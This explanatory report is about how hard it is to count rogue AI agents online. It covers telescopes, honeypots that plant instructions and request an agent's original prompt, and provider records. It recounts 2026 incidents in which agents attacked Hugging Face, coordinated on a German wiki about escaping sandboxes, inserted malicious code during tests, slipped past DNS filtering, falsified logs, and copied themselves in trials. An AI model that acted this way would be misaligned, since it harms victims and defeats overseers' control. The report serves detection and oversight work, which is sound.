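An agent on a rented server typically sends text to a hosted model, receives an instruction, carries it out and reports the result. Its packets go only to the model provider and the sites it uses, not to randomly chosen targets as the formula assumes. None reach unused addresses, so *p* is zero, as it is for bots that contact only their controller, and a telescope would never detect the agent.

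An active scan might find a rented server's remote-login service, but servers that have nothing to do with AI run the same service. The cloud company could check which of its servers connect to a model provider, but this would also pick up ordinary chatbots and translation tools. Only the address is easy to track, because a rented server usually keeps the same one until the customer gives it up.

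An agent that runs downloaded weights does not contact a model provider. Its traffic can consist entirely of encrypted web requests, much like a browser's. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn of attacks from open models running on private machines, beyond the reach of any model provider or cloud company. The site that distributes the weights records each download, but many people download models for other purposes, and one download can supply any number of machines.

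The machine's owner has the best chance of noticing a large model running on it, since the model uses a lot of memory and processing power. Nearly all of the cameras and routers that Mirai infected have too little of both to run one. An estimate of how many compromised machines could run a particular model would therefore give an upper limit on how many are running it, though the limit would probably be far above the actual number.

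### Why a host count is not an agent count

Even a perfect count of hosts would leave the number of agents unknown. The attack on Hugging Face shows how widely the possible totals can differ. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the attack at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account.

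| Unit | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI models involved | 2 | OpenAI |
| Agents started in the tests | Tens of thousands | METR |
| Agents that used a shared message board | About 1,200 | METR |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | METR |
| Hugging Face workers that ran the agents' code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Events in the attack log | More than 17,000 | Hugging Face |

The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* adds to the confusion by describing the two models behind the attack as two agents.

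The 41 workers were programs that process uploaded datasets, and several can run on one machine, so even that figure is not a count of hosts. The agents kept running at OpenAI and installed a script on the workers that fetched new commands every five seconds. A scan that recognised the script would have found compromised workers but no agents. Counting source addresses could have undercounted the agents, because hundreds of them shared a package server (a store of software for them to install) as their main route to the internet.

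If an average of *k* agents are active on each of *H* hosts, and each agent is active on an average of *m* hosts, then the number of agent-host pairs is both *Hk* and *m* times the number of agents. Therefore

agents = *Hk* / *m*

If each host has *k* = 20 agents and each agent uses *m* = 4 hosts, then 1,000 hosts correspond to 5,000 agents. Scans and telescopes don't measure *k* or *m*. If *k* could be anything from 1 to 100 and *m* anything from 1 to 10, the same 1,000 hosts could correspond to as few as 100 agents or as many as 100,000.

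The count also depends on when one agent ends and another begins. METR's investigators counted each run at a task as an agent. By that rule, someone who restarts a personal assistant ten times a day has ten agents, even though they have only one installation.

Names are no more reliable for counting agents. In May and June 2026, agents that researchers traced to OpenAI used a little-visited German wiki for programmers to exchange answers to test questions. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they posted under 3,700 names in six weeks. That is not a count of agents, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one, just as user IDs in chat-room botnets did not correspond to machines.

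### Decoys that test for an AI model

A decoy server can test something that a silent telescope cannot, which is whether a visitor understands written instructions. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe a set of decoys that they built at Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI. The test works as follows:

1. The decoy imitates a badly secured server that accepts SSH logins. Its welcome message, some of its files and the output of common commands contain text addressed to an AI model, such as a request to enter a certain meaningless command before doing anything else.
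2. An ordinary attack program carries on without reacting to the text. If a visitor obeys, further messages set a simple question or ask for the visitor's original instructions.
3. A person could also read the text and play along, so the researchers check the response time. Their own test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for someone who has to read and type.

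Most ordinary attack programs also respond within 1.7 seconds, so the timing test is useful only for visitors that have already passed the prompt test. Palisade calls a visitor that passes the prompt test a potential AI agent, and one that passes both tests a confirmed AI agent.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions, 8 of them from potential agents. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones up to December 2025. The 14 is a count of attempts, which came from only seven addresses. Two of those addresses, which made six of the attempts between them, are in the same /24, so there may have been fewer than seven attackers.

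The detection rate did not rise, with 8 potential agents in the first 8.1 million interactions and 6 in the next 8.5 million. These counts are weak evidence about the number of attacking agents, because the researchers calibrated the test on a 2024 model, and a newer one might ignore the planted text or take longer than 1.7 seconds to reason about it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that some agents recognise decoys and avoid them. The counts also end before the incidents of 2026.

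A better test would still not yield a population estimate, because the visitors select themselves. Palisade made its decoys easy to find by giving them domain names that suggested sensitive government systems and having them listed on Shodan and Censys. Attackers who use those search engines were far more likely to arrive than attackers who already had a target, and an agent used only to answer e-mail would never arrive. The count could be scaled up only if visitors had chosen addresses at random. Each of the project's 10 addresses would then represent about 430 million others, and three confirmed visits would imply nearly 1.3 billion across the internet.

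The share of interactions is no better an estimate of the share of attackers that are AI agents. One address made 156,368 attempts, so the 16.6 million interactions did not come from 16.6 million different attackers. Reworr and Volkov warned that their decoys covered only a narrow slice of attack traffic and that the results might not apply elsewhere.

Newer decoys collect more information about each visitor. *Say Shibboleth* describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services to suit the agent's actions so far, and AgentTrap, whose false replies build on one another. Both keep an agent occupied longer, but they do not make the visitors a more representative sample.

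Random-probing agents are an exception. Researchers could put the planted text on a replying telescope, which agents would reach with a chance *P* that the detection formula supplies. If a share *s* of agents obey the text, then

agents = number that pass / (*P* × *s*)

With 50 passes, *P* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, the estimate is 167. However, nobody knows the value of *s* for agents in the wild. The model itself would also have to read the reply, which might never happen if another program does the scanning.

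### Records held by providers

Agents that never contact a telescope or a decoy still use services that keep records. Each type of record covers a different group.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bills | Cloud companies | Customers, rented servers and hours of use | What each server is doing, and machines outside the cloud |
| Requests to hosted models | Model providers | Accounts, sessions and uses of tools | Agents that run downloaded weights |
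| Traffic summaries | Security and network companies | Requests to customers' websites | Agents that look like ordinary browsers, and all other sites |

Model providers are best placed to make an estimate because they can draw a random sample from a complete list of accounts. Suppose a provider has 5 million active accounts on a given day, examines 10,000 at random and finds that 300 are running agents without supervision. The share is 3%, with a margin of error of 0.33 percentage points, so the estimate is 150,000 accounts, plus or minus about 17,000. ZMap users apply the same calculation to random addresses. The calculation depends on every account having a known chance of selection, so it can't be used with decoys, where the chance of observing a given agent is unknown.

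Sampling would produce a count of accounts, and one account can run many agents. At OpenAI, many of the test agents shared a single set of credentials for the package server, so that server's account records could not be used to tell them apart. Rogue agents would be harder to find than unsupervised ones because they are probably rare, in which case even a low rate of false matches would produce far more false matches than true ones.

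Model providers can nevertheless connect events that look unrelated from outside. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. Each organisation could see only the attack on itself. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that attackers are already dividing their work among several models and companies, in which case no single provider's records would show the whole operation.

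Even complete records take a lot of work to interpret. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale.

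Cloud bills show who pays for a machine, but someone else may be using it. During the Hugging Face attack, agents took control of a container (an isolated workspace on a shared machine) that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it to relay their traffic. A count based on customer accounts would have attributed that activity to the customer. Bills could still help set an upper limit on the number of agents, because agents that run large models need expensive hardware that somebody pays for.

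Traffic summaries count requests rather than agents. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) describes a report by the company Human Security, which analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025. The company found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled that year. Traffic from agents and AI-controlled browsers grew even faster, though it remained a tiny percentage of the total. One agent comparing prices can make thousands of requests while another makes ten, so growth in traffic does not show how much the number of agents grew.

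### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In four incidents in 2026, AI agents reached or acted on the internet in ways their operators had not intended, and none of the incidents was discovered through a network telescope or an internet-wide scan.

| Incident | Dates of activity | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | The victim's own monitoring |
| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A search by outside researchers in late August |
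| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25 to 28 July | A general security alert on 28 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using an AI model to sift its security alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible or whether they used a hosted model or downloaded weights. OpenAI had already investigated alerts about the agents in late June and early July but had not understood how significant they were. A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen credentials. The two companies connected the agents to the intrusion by comparing records, when Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

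The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, including an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in two. Because AISI had a record of every run, it could calculate that 8% of runs included unsanctioned actions. That rate does not apply to models in ordinary use, because AISI had enabled internet access and switched off some safeguards.

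In September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the filtering of its DNS lookups and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for two and a half hours after the first alert.

The German wiki is the only one of the four that outsiders found by searching the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June but treated them as spam. After the Hugging Face attack, four researchers looked for other agents. They asked an AI model which kinds of website a program could write to with only a simple page request, and its suggestions included old wikis. Reuters reported that they found more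 than 15,000 edits by agents on the German wiki.

### Whether such traces could support a count

The wiki posts are the best evidence that agents can leave traces that outsiders can search for. The agents gave themselves odd names and reused phrases, which served as a signature. According to Reuters, many investigators found further activity by matching text from the wiki to identical text elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites within a week.

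Searching for known phrases finds examples of affected sites but doesn't show how many there are. A random sample could estimate that number. If researchers drew 1,000 old wikis at random from a full list and found no traces of agents, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the wikis on the list had such traces. The number of agents would still be unknown. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a university's public statistics page that recorded tens of thousands of requests from agents for a single address, which could have come from a few agents or many.

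A search for this signature would also miss some agents. The wiki agents seem to have come from one company and worked on similar tasks, which may explain their similar writing, and they posted in public so that other agents would read the messages. Agents with different owners would have no reason to share these habits. Even on the wiki, only about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), so a search for such names would have missed the rest. Most of the finds that Axios described were small, most had not been traced to any company, and many lacked independent confirmation.

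Agents that copied themselves from machine to machine would be closer to a worm, and Palisade Research has tested whether current models can do this. According to Euronews (2026), the agent in each trial had to find a flaw in another computer, break in, steal login details, transfer the files and start a working copy of itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of trials, up from about 5% for Opus 4 in May 2025, according to The Decoder. The researchers had told the models to do it, so the tests don't show whether models would try it without being told to.

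In the tests, Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because they have no access to their own weights. This complicates counting, since a signature based on the first agent's model might not match any of the copies. The provider of the first model would also have no record of what the copies did. Nobody appears to have documented agents spreading this way outside tests, and AISI reported no clear indication of such activity in its own incident outside testing. However, the absence of reports is weak evidence because outsiders can see so few of the records.

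Several proposals would make agents easier to count. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that agents carry a persistent, unforgeable digital identifier when they connect to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Operators could then count identifiers instead of addresses, much as the Torpig researchers did with bots. The count would cover only agents whose owners had registered them, and an agent on a compromised machine would probably have no identifier.

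Another proposal is an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others would pool signs of attacks by agents. If members recorded agents in a way that let them match entries, analysts could compare a cloud company's list with a model provider's and estimate how many agents both had missed. This would work best for agents that rent a server and call a hosted model, since they can appear on both lists. An agent running downloaded weights on someone's home computer would appear on neither list.
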